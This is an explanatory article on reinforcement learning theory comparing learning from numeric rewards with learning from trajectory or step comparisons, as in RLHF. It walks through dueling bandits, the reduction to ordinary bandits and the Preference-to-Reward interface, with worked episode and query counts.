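# Is learning from trajectory comparisons harder than learning from numeric rewards?

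## What the learner is told: rewards, scores and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the learner (or agent) learns by trial and error which actions to take in an environment, using feedback on how well it did. In the standard form of the problem, the feedback is a number after every action, called the reward, such as points in a video game. The learner tries to collect as much total reward as possible.

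For many tasks, nobody can write down such a number. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, give the example of scoring each movement of a robot scrambling eggs. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that people also struggle to rate every word piece of a generated answer, and that it is more realistic to show them two texts and ask which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that developers use to fit language models to people's wishes, mostly works like this. In its most common setting, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a person compares two attempts at a task, or pieces of two attempts. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*,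 also start from the observation that human feedback often comes as preferences and seldom as calibrated numbers.

A single choice between two whole attempts seems to give a learner much less information than a number after every action. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) examines whether learning from such comparisons is harder. The answer depends on what "harder" means and on which part of the feedback is missing.

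### The decision problem

Theorists model the task as an episodic Markov decision process. At each step, the learner is in a state, picks an action, earns a reward that depends on both, and moves to a next state, which may be random. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state, the action and the step number. An episode ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon, and then a new one begins. The full sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, written τ, and r(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state at each step, and its value is the average total reward it earns per episode. An optimal policy has the highest value.

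For example, a robot might deliver one parcel per episode in two steps, so H = 2. At the entrance, it takes either the slow stairs (reward 0.2) or the lift (reward 0.6). The stairs always lead to the front hall. The lift goes there half the time and to a back corridor the other half. The robot then either rings a bell or leaves the parcel on the floor. In the front hall, ringing earns 1.0 and leaving the parcel earns 0.4. In the back corridor, where nobody hears the bell, ringing earns 0.1 and leaving the parcel earns 0.3.

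If the learner takes the lift, its best policy is to ring in the front hall and leave the parcel in the corridor. This is worth 0.6 + ½ × 1.0 + ½ × 0.3 = 1.25. Taking the stairs and ringing is worth 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. So the lift is better by 0.05 on average, although it yields only 0.9 when it leads to the corridor. At the start, the learner knows neither the rewards nor the odds of the lift leading to each place.

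### Four kinds of feedback

Suppose the robot took the lift, came out in the front hall and rang. A person or a sensor could report on this episode in four ways.

| | After each step | Once for the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Per-step reward: 0.6 for the lift, then 1.0 for ringing | Trajectory score: 1.6 |
| A comparison | Per-step comparison: taking the lift was better than taking the stairs | Trajectory comparison: this delivery was better than yesterday's |

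In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) define both entries in the top row, calling them process reward and outcome reward. Both may be noisy, equal to the true reward or the true sum only on average. Wang and colleagues cover both entries in the bottom row.

Going from left to right in the table, the learner loses the breakdown of the score. A score of 1.6 doesn't show how much the lift contributed and how much the bell did, and working this out is the problem of credit assignment. The learner can recover some of the breakdown from other scores. If the robot also scores 1.2 with the stairs and the bell, subtraction shows that the lift is worth 0.4 more than the stairs. This requires a second trajectory and the assumption that each score is the sum of separate contributions.

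Going from top to bottom, the learner loses the numeric amounts and keeps only an order, with some errors in it. This can happen without the loss of per-step feedback. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) notes in its review of the field that work assuming comparisons of single state-action pairs avoids credit assignment altogether. A learner that receives trajectory scores, meanwhile, has to assign credit even though it sees no comparisons. Moving from per-step rewards to trajectory comparisons therefore changes two things at once, and anyone who finds the comparisons harder to learn from has to identify which change made them so.

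The two losses also compound. Du and colleagues cut each episode into m equal segments and gave feedback at the end of each one, so m = H means feedback at every step and m = 1 means one label per trajectory. When the feedback was the noisy sum of the segment's rewards, the minimum reward a learner must lose while learning hardly depended on m. They then replaced the sum with a thumbs up or thumbs down, where the probability of a thumbs up follows an S-shaped curve in the segment's reward. The loss then grew with a factor of exp(H·r_max / 2m), where r_max is the largest size of a single reward. With H = 10 and r_max = 1, this factor is 148 for one label per trajectory, 12 for two labels and 1.6 for ten. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear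 Function Approximation*, find the same contrast in large state spaces where rewards and transitions are linear in known features.

A thumbs up rates one segment rather than comparing two, but both kinds of feedback pass a sum of rewards through a similar curve, so the same warning applies to both. Having only one label per trajectory may make learning slightly harder if the label is a number, but much harder if it is a single bit. The result for numeric labels holds for small tables of states and for linear rewards. Chen and colleagues construct other classes of rewards for which moving from per-step rewards to trajectory scores is enough to make learning exponentially harder.

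### The comparison oracle

Theorists use the word "oracle" for anything that answers a learner's queries. Here it stands for the human judge. Wang and colleagues define a comparison oracle as follows: it takes two trajectories τ1 and τ2 and returns 1, meaning that τ1 is better, with probability

σ(r(τ1) − r(τ2)),

and otherwise returns 0. The function σ is the link function. It rises with the difference in reward and equals ½ when the difference is zero. They also require that both trajectories come from actual episodes, since a person may have no sensible opinion about an artificial one. For per-step comparisons the same definition applies, with two state-action pairs in the place of the trajectories.

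The usual link function is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. The lucky lift delivery is worth 1.6 and the stairs delivery 1.2. The difference is 0.4, so the judge prefers the lift delivery with probability 0.60 and picks the worse one two times in five. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chen and colleagues include a scale β that multiplies the rewards and describes how decisive the judge is. With β = 5, the 0.60 becomes 0.88.

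The curve flattens at its ends, so large reward differences are harder to estimate from the judge's answers than small ones. Between differences of 0 and 1, the probability rises by 23 percentage points. Between 5 and 6, it rises by less than half a point, because the judge nearly always prefers the better trajectory in both cases. To estimate a difference with a standard error of 0.04, a learner needs about 2,500 answers if the difference is close to 0 and about 94,000 if it is close to 5. Comparisons are therefore most informative when the two trajectories have similar rewards, even though the judge errs most often in those cases. Wu and Sun capture the flattening with a constant κ, the inverse of the smallest slope they assume for the link function over all possible differences. For the logistic curve and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H), which is about 22,000 at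 H = 10. Their guarantees worsen polynomially as κ grows.

Comparisons also cannot tell the learner whether a constant has been added to every trajectory's reward, however many it collects. Adding a constant c leaves each difference r(τ1) − r(τ2) unchanged, and therefore each comparison probability too. For example, the judge would give the same answers if every delivery were worth 100 more. Wang and colleagues therefore add an unknown constant to every reward function they consider. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) goes further, stating all its guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities and using the reward only as a convenient way to compute them.

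The missing constant does not affect the choice of policy, since it raises the value of every policy equally. With per-step comparisons, this holds only under two conditions. First, all episodes must have the same length H, so that a constant c added to every step adds H·c to every trajectory. Second, the judge must compare across states. If the judge compared only actions in the same place, the robot would learn that ringing beats leaving in the front hall, but not whether the front hall is a better place to be than the corridor, so it could not choose between the stairs and the lift.

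### Do comparisons carry less information?

A learner who knows the exact rewards and the link function can compute the probability of every comparison outcome and use it to simulate the judge's answers. An algorithm that learns from comparisons would therefore also work for a learner with exact rewards. A learner who sees only comparisons cannot simulate exact rewards as easily, because each answer is one random bit. It has to recover a quantity from many such bits through a link function that is nearly flat in places. This is why Chen and colleagues and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) call comparisons the weaker feedback.

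Wang and colleagues write that preferences "arguably" contain less information. The hedge is worth keeping because the coin-tossing argument needs exact rewards, and real rewards are often noisy. Suppose one trajectory scores 6 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while another always scores 0. The difference in expected score is 6p. At p = ½ it is 3, so the oracle would prefer the first trajectory with probability σ(3), or about 0.95. A learner who sees one score from each trajectory and applies σ to the observed difference would use σ(6) half the time and σ(0) the other half, and so would prefer the first trajectory with probability of about 0.75. No rule based on one score from each trajectory can match the oracle for every p, because the rule's probability of preferring the first trajectory is linear in p and σ(6p) is not.

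A single noisy score per trajectory does not generally let a learner imitate a comparison exactly. An exception is the linear link σ(x) = (x + 1)/2, which Wu and Sun mention for total rewards between 0 and 1. If the noisy scores also stay between 0 and 1, the noise averages out, and one score from each trajectory is enough to simulate a comparison with exactly the right probabilities. With other links, the learner can get as close as it likes by averaging many scores of the same trajectory, but this increases the number of scores it needs.

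### Episodes, answers and computing time

Wu and Sun ask for efficiency in three respects: the number of episodes the learner must run (sample complexity), the number of comparisons it must ask for (query complexity), and the computation needed to turn the data into a policy.

The number of episodes can differ from the number of human answers because a learner can run episodes without asking anyone about them. Human answers are often more expensive. Wu and Sun note that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022, had about 30,000 instances of such feedback, while its underlying model was trained on an internet-scale body of text. The algorithm in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes advantage of this difference by exploring first, without any reward, and collecting human answers afterwards. The number of answers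 therefore depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on how the environment moves from state to state. An algorithm that does well on both measures may still need too much computation. Wu and Sun list several earlier algorithms that need few episodes but have to search a set of policies that can be exponentially large, even when the states fit in a small table.

Theorists measure success in two ways. The first is to count the episodes an algorithm runs before it stops and names a policy, which must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, as Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) do in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best; in the delivery example, taking the stairs and ringing is 0.05-optimal. The second is regret, which is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy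 in use, summed over all episodes. A robot that uses the stairs policy for 100 episodes and then switches permanently to the best policy has a regret of 5. When the learner runs two policies per round to compare them, Wu and Sun include the shortfall of both in the regret.

An upper bound guarantees that a particular algorithm needs at most a certain number of episodes on every problem in a class, while a lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, some problem in the class requires at least a certain number. Domingues and colleagues prove their lower bound with a family of almost identical problems. The agent chooses how long to wait at the start, then walks down a tree of states. At the bottom, one action, taken in one particular state at one particular step, slightly raises the chance of reaching the only state that gives a reward. Finding this combination of step, state and action is like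 looking for one slightly better slot machine among roughly H·S·A of them, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They conclude that about (H³SA/ε²)·log(1/δ) episodes are necessary.

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes an algorithm for which the same number of episodes is sufficient, apart from logarithmic factors. Up to those factors, this is therefore the number that the problem requires, even with the best possible algorithm. With 10 steps, 20 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, and halving ε quadruples it. For regret over K episodes, the matching figure is √(H³SAK). *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) removes the last logarithmic factors from the upper bound on regret, for large K and a learner that knows the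 reward function in advance.

All these figures are for per-step rewards between 0 and 1, and they are the baseline for measuring how much extra data comparisons require. (Chen and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to at most 1, so powers of H in their bounds are not directly comparable with these.) The hard problems of Domingues and colleagues share the same reward function and differ only in their transitions. The learner therefore uses its episodes to find out how the environment behaves, and would need them even if it knew every reward. Comparisons make the rewards harder to learn, but the learner still observes transitions in the same way, so it is at least possible that comparisons add many human answers and few episodes.

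We can check this with a reduction, which solves a new problem by translating it into an old one that already has a good algorithm. If the translation adds little work, the new problem cannot be much harder than the old one. Wang and colleagues translate comparisons into approximate rewards and give these to a standard algorithm, which needs no more episodes than it would with numeric rewards. Their result assumes that the judge's answers come from a reward through a known link function with no flat stretches, so it does not cover preferences that come from no reward at all.

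## A single choice: comparing options instead of rating them

The effect of replacing numeric rewards with comparisons is easiest to see in episodes with a single step (H = 1). In this setting, known as a multi-armed bandit, the learner picks one of K options, gets its feedback and starts again. Because the whole trajectory is one action, there is no credit to assign across steps, and the only difference left to study is whether the feedback is a number or a comparison.

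In an ordinary bandit, each option x has an unknown average reward μ(x) between 0 and 1. The learner picks one option per round and sees a noisy reward. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the large literature on dueling bandits.

### Regret with two options per round

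In an ordinary bandit, a round's regret is μ(x*) − μ(x), where x* is the best option and x the chosen one. In a duel there are two chosen options, x and y. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, charge the learner for the average of the two:

μ(x*) − (μ(x) + μ(y))/2.

The motivating example is a search engine that merges two rankings into one results page and infers from the clicks which ranking the user prefers. The user sees results from both rankings, even if one is worse.

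Suppose two options have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. A duel between them has a regret of 0.05, and a duel of the worse option against itself has a regret of 0.1. A duel of the better option against itself has no regret, but its outcome is a fair coin toss, so it gives the learner no information. A dueling learner therefore has to include an inferior option, and accept some regret, whenever it gathers information, while an ordinary learner can improve its estimate of the best option by continuing to pick it.

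*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, defines regret without rewards. The regret for choosing an option is the probability that the best option would beat it, minus ½. Strong regret adds this up for both chosen options, while weak regret counts only the better of the two. If the win probability is linear in the reward difference, strong regret equals the regret defined by Ailon and colleagues.

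### How much one comparison tells the learner

The number of duels needed to find out that 0.6 beats 0.5 is inversely proportional to the squared signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the average difference divided by the variance of the difference. The last column below gives the number of duels at which the average difference reaches two standard errors.

| Feedback from one pair | Signal | Variance | Squared ratio | Pairs needed |
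|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 0/1 rewards | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 | 0.020 | about 200 |
| Comparison, linear link (win probability 0.55) | 0.05 | 0.2475 | 0.010 | about 400 |
| Comparison, logistic link (win probability 0.525) | 0.025 | 0.2494 | 0.0025 | about 1,600 |

Comparisons therefore cost about 2 or 8 times as much data, depending on the link function.

The factor of 2 comes from breaking ties at random, which doubles the variance. To simulate a linear-link comparison from two 0/1 rewards, a learner lets a success beat a failure and tosses a coin when the rewards are equal. Half of all pairs are ties, so the better option wins with probability 0.3 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.55, as the linear link requires.

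The remaining factor of 4 comes from the slope of the link function. At equal rewards, the linear link has a slope of ½ and the logistic curve a slope of ¼, and the ratio squares this twofold difference. The factor depends on the scale and disappears if the judge is twice as decisive (β = 2). With β = 5, the better option wins with probability 0.62 and the squared ratio is 0.064, so one comparison is worth about three times as much as two 0/1 rewards. This is possible because the judge in this model compares average rewards, not single noisy ones.

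A pair of 0/1 rewards contains two bits and a comparison contains one, so the difference in bits could explain a factor of 2 at most. It cannot explain the factor of 8, or the case in which a one-bit comparison is more useful than two one-bit rewards.

Ratings can be much better than this. If each rating had a standard deviation of 0.05, the squared ratio would be 2, about 200 times that of the linear comparison. That advantage would come from the ratings' low variance. A rating with many decimal places but the variance of a 0/1 reward would have the same squared ratio as the 0/1 reward.

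### Three ways to reuse an ordinary bandit algorithm

Ailon and colleagues turn dueling bandit problems into ordinary bandit problems, using an existing bandit algorithm as a component. The algorithm proposes an option and receives a number between 0 and 1, which in all three of their methods is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Their main theorems assume the linear link.

**Doubler** divides time into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. The bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand option and receives a reward of 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The left-hand option is drawn at random from everything the right-hand side played in the previous epoch, so its distribution is fixed within an epoch. If the left-hand option's average reward is 0.55, the two options in the example win with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475. The better option still wins more often, but the gap is half the original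 0.1. The bandit algorithm therefore faces an ordinary bandit problem with 0/1 rewards and halved gaps, and its usual guarantee applies.

The left-hand side repeats the previous epoch's mistakes at the same average rate, for twice as many rounds. Doubler multiplies the component's regret by only a constant if that regret grows like a power of T, such as √T, but by a factor of log T if it grows like log T. When the component is UCB, a standard algorithm that always picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, Doubler's regret is of order log²T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best option and the inferior one. Doubler also works for infinitely many options if the component does.

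**MultiSBM** removes the extra logarithm when the number of options is finite. It runs K copies of the bandit algorithm, one for each possible left-hand option. In each round, the left-hand option is the right-hand option from the previous round. That option's copy picks the new right-hand option and receives the result of the comparison. Each copy always compares against the same left-hand option, so it too has an ordinary bandit problem with halved gaps.

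Using K copies does not multiply the regret by K, because a copy runs only after its own option has appeared on the right, and inferior options soon become rare there. Their copies run only about log T times. Each copy's regret is logarithmic in its own number of runs, so these copies contribute terms of order log log T. The best option's copy accounts for nearly all the rest. For large T, the regret is of order log T times the sum of 1/Δ, the same as for UCB with numeric rewards. The proof requires the copied algorithm to overplay bad options only very rarely, and UCB meets this requirement with slightly wider confidence intervals. A preliminary extension covers some other link functions and changes only the lower-order terms. A variant tested in *Dueling Bandits* (2022) roughly halved MultiSBM's regret.

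**Sparring** is the simplest of the three. Two copies of the bandit algorithm each choose an option, and the copy whose option wins receives a 1 and the other a 0. In simulations with six options and up to 32,000 rounds, it had the lowest regret in every setting, including ones with nonlinear links and one with preferences estimated from a real search engine. However, Ailon and colleagues could only conjecture a regret bound for fixed average rewards. Each copy's win rates shift over time because its opponent is learning too. Suppose the right-hand copy plays the 0.5 option and later switches to the 0.6 option. The left-hand copy wins half the time with the 0.5 option before the switch and half the time with the 0.6 option after it, so an algorithm that averages over the whole history can confuse the two options.

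In experiments, *Tsallis-INF* (2018) showed that UCB and another standard method may suffer almost linear regret in such shifting environments. The paper's Tsallis-INF algorithm can handle these environments, and it gives Sparring a proven guarantee under the linear link.

Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, then showed that the link function is unnecessary. In every round one copy wins and the other loses, so their losses always add up to 1. Comparing this with what the best option would have lost against the same two opponents shows that the expected dueling regret, measured in win probabilities, is exactly the average of the two copies' ordinary regrets. If the copies run the right algorithm, the dueling regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1, even if the preferences change from round to round. If preferences are fixed and one option beats each of the others more than half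 the time, the regret is also at most about 4 log T times the sum of 1/Δ, where Δ is now the best option's win probability minus ½. Dueling learners can waste a lot of data on pairs that don't matter. An earlier algorithm in the same paper, which compares all remaining pairs in turn, has a guarantee that is worse by a factor of up to K.

### Could any algorithm do better?

Yue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order (K/ε)·log T in the worst case, where ε is how far the best option's probability of winning a duel exceeds ½. In the hard problems they construct, every better option beats every worse one with probability ½ + ε. To rule out an option as the best, the learner must include it in about log T/ε² duels, and each of these duels adds at least ε to the regret. Their algorithm matches the bound up to a constant. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling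 Bandit Problem* (2015) later gave a sharper bound for large T and the first algorithm to match it.

This has the same form as the numeric rate, K·log T/Δ, but the units differ. In the example, Δ = 0.1 in reward, while ε is 0.05 with the linear link and 0.025 with the logistic one. Measured in reward, the regret is proportional to Δ/ε², which is 40 with the linear link and 160 with the logistic one, the same factor of 4 as before.

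Ailon and colleagues obtain lower bounds by reversing the reduction. A learner with numeric rewards can run a dueling algorithm by trying both options the algorithm picks and using the two rewards to simulate the comparison. The learner's regret is then at most twice that of the dueling algorithm. Under the linear link, dueling algorithms therefore cannot beat the numeric lower bounds by more than a factor of 2. These bounds include the √(KT) bound for the hardest problems, which Saha and Gaillard's guarantee matches.

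### Contexts and large sets of options

In many applications the best option depends on a context, such as the user's search query. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, assume that the win probabilities belong to a known class of functions. Their algorithm reduces the problem to regression, predicting duel outcomes with small squared error. They measure regret against an opponent who knows the average preferences and picks the best reply in each context. This measure makes sense even when no option beats all the others and the natural target is a randomized choice, called the von Neumann winner.

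For a finite class, their regret is of order √(KT·log|F|), which is optimal. Without contexts, the same method gives √(K³T), which is K times the optimal rate. For numeric rewards, *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) reaches √(KT·log N) with N candidate policies, up to logarithmic factors, which is also optimal. The result is similar when rewards are linear in d known features. *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits* (2026) cites a lower bound of d√T for numeric feedback.

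| Problem | Numeric rewards | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| K options, fixed gaps | Σ log T/Δ | Σ log T/Δ, with gaps in win probability |
| K options, hardest gaps | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| Contexts, N candidates | √(KT·log N) | √(KT·log N) |
| Linear rewards, d features | d√T | d√T |

*Optimal rates of regret, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the flatness of the link function.*

*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025) extends the pattern to reward functions described by common kernels, which measure how similar two options are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option is of the same order as the number of numeric rewards needed.

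These results used to be weakest where the link function is flat. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single step, the constant κ from the previous section is only about 5, so the logistic curve is nearly straight over that range. If rewards range from −B to B, κ grows like e^(2B), and older bounds multiplied the whole regret by it. The same constant appears in problems without comparisons. In a logistic bandit, the learner picks one option and sees a success or failure whose probability follows the logistic curve, and the regret bound in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (2026) also contains κ. For rewards modelled by neural networks, *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) reduces the factor from κ to √κ in both logistic bandits and duels.

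*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the exponential factor from the part of the regret that grows like √T. Its algorithm pairs the option that currently looks best with a challenger that either has a high estimated reward or would expose disagreement among the reward functions that still fit the data. As learning proceeds, both options come close to the best one, so the learner ends up comparing options with similar rewards, and these comparisons are the informative ones. The regret has to count both options because otherwise the learner could pair a good option with a terrible challenger without penalty.

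For linear rewards, their bound is of order d√(BT) plus d²B²/σ′(2B)², where σ′(2B) is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible difference. The second term hardly grows with T, but it can be enormous. At B = 1 with ten features, it is about 9,000, and the first term exceeds it only after some 800,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. At B = 5, the range of total rewards in an episode of ten steps, the second term is about 12 billion even with a single feature, and the first term takes more than 10¹⁹ rounds to exceed it. The bound may well be pessimistic, but it suggests that the exponential term becomes negligible only when the learner has a great deal of data.

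## Turning comparisons into rewards for a standard algorithm

In a single choice, the learner only has to find the best option, so Doubler and its relatives can treat wins and losses as rewards. With several steps, this can lead to the wrong policy, because the learner adds rewards across steps and averages them over random outcomes. Suppose a decisive judge (β = 5) compares each step of the parcel robot with ringing the bell in the front hall. The stairs win with probability 0.02, the lift with 0.12, ringing with 0.50 and leaving the parcel in the corridor with 0.03. With these probabilities as rewards, taking the stairs and ringing would be worth 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52, and the best lift policy only 0.12 + ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.03, or about 0.38. The robot would take the stairs, although the lift is better by 0.05 in true reward. The link function has shrunk the lift's advantage over the stairs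 from 0.4 to 0.10, but the front hall's advantage over the corridor only from 0.7 to 0.47.

Wang and colleagues avoid this by inverting the link function before the feedback reaches the learner. Their Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R) sits between the human judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm runs episodes and requests rewards as usual, and the interface supplies approximate ones. It queries the judge only when earlier answers aren't enough to estimate the reward.

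### The interface line by line

P2R needs a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It also needs a known link function σ whose slope is at least α > 0 over all possible reward differences, since comparisons may otherwise fail to determine the best policy. In the steps below, τ is either a whole trajectory or a single state-action pair.

1. Run a random policy once and keep the result, τ0, as a fixed reference.
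2. Let B be the set of reward functions that are still possible. At first, this is the whole class.
3. When the algorithm requests a reward for τ, check whether τ already has a label. If so, return it.
4. If not, compute r(τ) − r(τ0) for every function r in B. If all these values lie within 2ε0 of each other, return any one of them without asking the judge.
5. If they lie further apart, ask the judge m times to compare τ with τ0, and record the share ō of answers in favour of τ.
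6. Take as the label the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) is closest to ō.
7. Delete from B every function that no longer fits the judge's answers. For a function to stay, the squared gaps between r(τ) − r(τ0) and the label, added up over all labels obtained from the judge, must not exceed ε0²/4. Then return the new label.

In the example, ringing in the front hall is the reference. If the lift wins 120 of 1,000 comparisons, ō is 0.12 and the inverted curve gives −0.40, which is the lift's reward of 0.6 minus the 1.0 for ringing. Every label is 1.0 too low, which doesn't affect the choice of policy because every delivery has two steps.

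In a dueling bandit, the learner has to play an opponent in every round and incur the regret. P2R plays its opponent for only one episode, because it records that episode and the judge can reuse the recording any number of times.

The agreement test in step 4 reduces the number of human answers needed if the rewards of different steps are related. Suppose the reward for a lift ride is proportional to the number of floors, and the learner knows this but not the rate. Accurate answers about one short ride and one long ride determine the rate and the offset from the reference, so P2R can label all the rides in between without asking the judge. If every step has its own unrelated reward, the candidates never agree about a step the judge has not seen.

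### Eluder dimension and robustness

The number of times P2R has to consult the judge depends on how often a new trajectory can still divide the remaining candidates. Wang and colleagues measure this with the eluder dimension. For a class of functions and a scale ε, it is the length of the longest sequence x1, …, xn with the following property: for some ε′ ≥ ε, every xi in the sequence has two functions f and g in the class with

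√( Σ (f(xj) − g(xj))², summed over j < i ) ≤ ε′ and |f(xi) − g(xi)| ≥ ε′.

In other words, f and g nearly agree on everything earlier in the sequence but disagree about the next item. The dimension is about S·A for a table of unrelated rewards, since each state-action pair can add one such disagreement, and about d for rewards that are linear in d known features.

Because of the unknown constant, the relevant class also contains shifted copies of every reward function. For linear rewards, this adds one dimension. For general classes, Wang and colleagues can only show that the dimension grows from d to at most about H·d^1.5/ε. Since their query count contains the square of the dimension, the unknown constant could make the count grow much faster as the required accuracy increases.

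P2R's labels are only approximate, so the algorithm that uses them must tolerate small errors. An algorithm is g(ε)-robust if it still finds an ε-optimal policy, with the same number of episodes, when every reward is off by up to g(ε). For small tables of states, algorithms can tolerate errors of up to ε/(4H) per step. Such errors change the value of any policy by at most ε/4, so a policy that is ε/2-optimal for the distorted rewards is ε-optimal for the true ones. Aiming for ε/2 quadruples the number of episodes if that number grows like 1/ε², but constant factors like this don't count in the theory.

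Wang and colleagues also show how to make any algorithm robust to small reward errors. The learner rounds each reward at random to 2H or −2H, with odds that preserve the average. If the algorithm needs C episodes and no reward is off by more than 1/C, the errors change the probability of any series of rounded rewards by at most a factor of e, so the risk of failure at most triples. However, with labels this accurate (g = 1/C), the number of human answers grows with the square of the number of episodes, so P2R keeps that number low only with algorithms that tolerate larger errors.

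### The guarantee and its proof

Let d be the eluder dimension of the enlarged reward class at scale ε0 = g(ε)/2, and suppose that a g(ε)-robust algorithm needs C(ε, δ) episodes with numeric rewards. By Theorem 4 of Wang and colleagues, the same algorithm combined with P2R finds an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. It uses C(ε, δ) episodes and, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of

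d² / (α² g(ε)²)

answers from the judge.

The proof first bounds the error in a single label. After m answers, the observed share ō is within about 1/√m of the true win probability. Because the link function has a slope of at least α, the resulting error in the reward difference is at most about 1/(α√m). Wang and colleagues choose m of order d/(α²ε0²) so that each label from the judge is accurate to ε0/(4√d).

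With this accuracy, the true reward function always stays in B, because its squared errors on d labels add up to at most d × ε0²/(16d) = ε0²/16, below the limit of ε0²/4. The labels that P2R assigns without asking the judge are therefore reliable too, since P2R skips the judge only if all functions in B, including the true one, agree to within 2ε0 = g(ε).

The bound follows from counting how often P2R consults the judge. Whenever it does, two functions in B differ by at least 2ε0 on the new trajectory, so at least one of them is wrong there by ε0 or more, even though it fits all the earlier labels. The eluder dimension limits how many such trajectories can occur in sequence, so at most d go to the judge. Each takes m answers, for a total of at most dm.

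### A table with 100 state-action pairs

Wang and colleagues first apply the theorem to problems whose states fit in a small table, with comparisons between single steps. They use UCBVI-BF, an algorithm that plans with optimistic estimates of each action's value and needs about H³SA/ε² episodes. By their Proposition 5, learning from comparisons takes the same number of episodes and about H²S²A²/(α²ε²) answers to comparisons.

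With S·A = 100, H = 10 and ε = 1 (out of a possible total reward of 10), this comes to 100,000 episodes and 10⁶/α² answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. The rewards of two single steps differ by at most 1, and the logistic curve has a slope of 0.197 at a difference of 1, so 1/α² is about 26. The learner would need 26 million human answers, or 260 per episode.

The bound on answers exceeds the bound on episodes whenever S·A is larger than α²H. In this example α²H is about 0.4, and with the same α, the two bounds would be equal only if an episode lasted about 2,600 steps. Both bounds grow like 1/ε², so requiring a better policy doesn't change which is larger. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that preference-based learning is possible with "small or no extra costs", which is true of episodes but not of human answers.

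The 26 million is an upper bound, and it is higher than necessary for a table. P2R makes each label 4√d times more accurate than ε0 because it uses old labels to predict new ones, and small errors could add up. In a table of unrelated rewards, old labels don't help predict new ones, so the learner can ask about each pair until its label is accurate to ε0 and then store it. This takes about H²SA/(α²ε²) answers, or 260,000 in the example. That is still more than the number of episodes, but it would be less for horizons above 26 steps.

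*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) obtains similar rates for tabular problems under different assumptions about the preferences. Its algorithm needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons. Any algorithm needs at least about SA/ε², so the number of human answers must grow with the size of the table.

P2R needs fewer queries per episode when the rewards are much simpler than the environment. Suppose the table has 10,000 state-action pairs, but the reward is linear in ten known features. The episode bound rises to 10 million because the learner still has to find out where each action leads. The query bound is about 10² × 10² × 26, or 260,000, which is about one query for every 38 episodes.

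For larger state spaces, Wang and colleagues combine P2R with GOLF, an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible value functions and follows the most optimistic one. GOLF needs about d_BE·H⁴·log|F|/ε² episodes, where |F| is the number of candidate value functions and d_BE, the Bellman–eluder dimension, measures how hard the values are to learn. By Proposition 6, the judge must give about d_BE·d²H²/(α²ε²) answers. This count now includes d_BE because GOLF tolerates less error in harder environments. For the number of answers to depend on the reward function alone, the algorithm's error tolerance must therefore not shrink as the environment gets harder.

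### Asking about everything, or fitting a reward first

A simpler reduction would ask the judge about every sample the algorithm collects. This doesn't need more episodes either, but the judge's workload grows with the length of training. In the example with 100 pairs, 100,000 episodes contain a million steps. Labeling each step to an accuracy of ε/H takes about 2,600 answers, so the judge would have to give 2.6 billion. Training would also stop after every episode to wait for the answers, whereas P2R needs at most d batches of questions, or 100 in this example.

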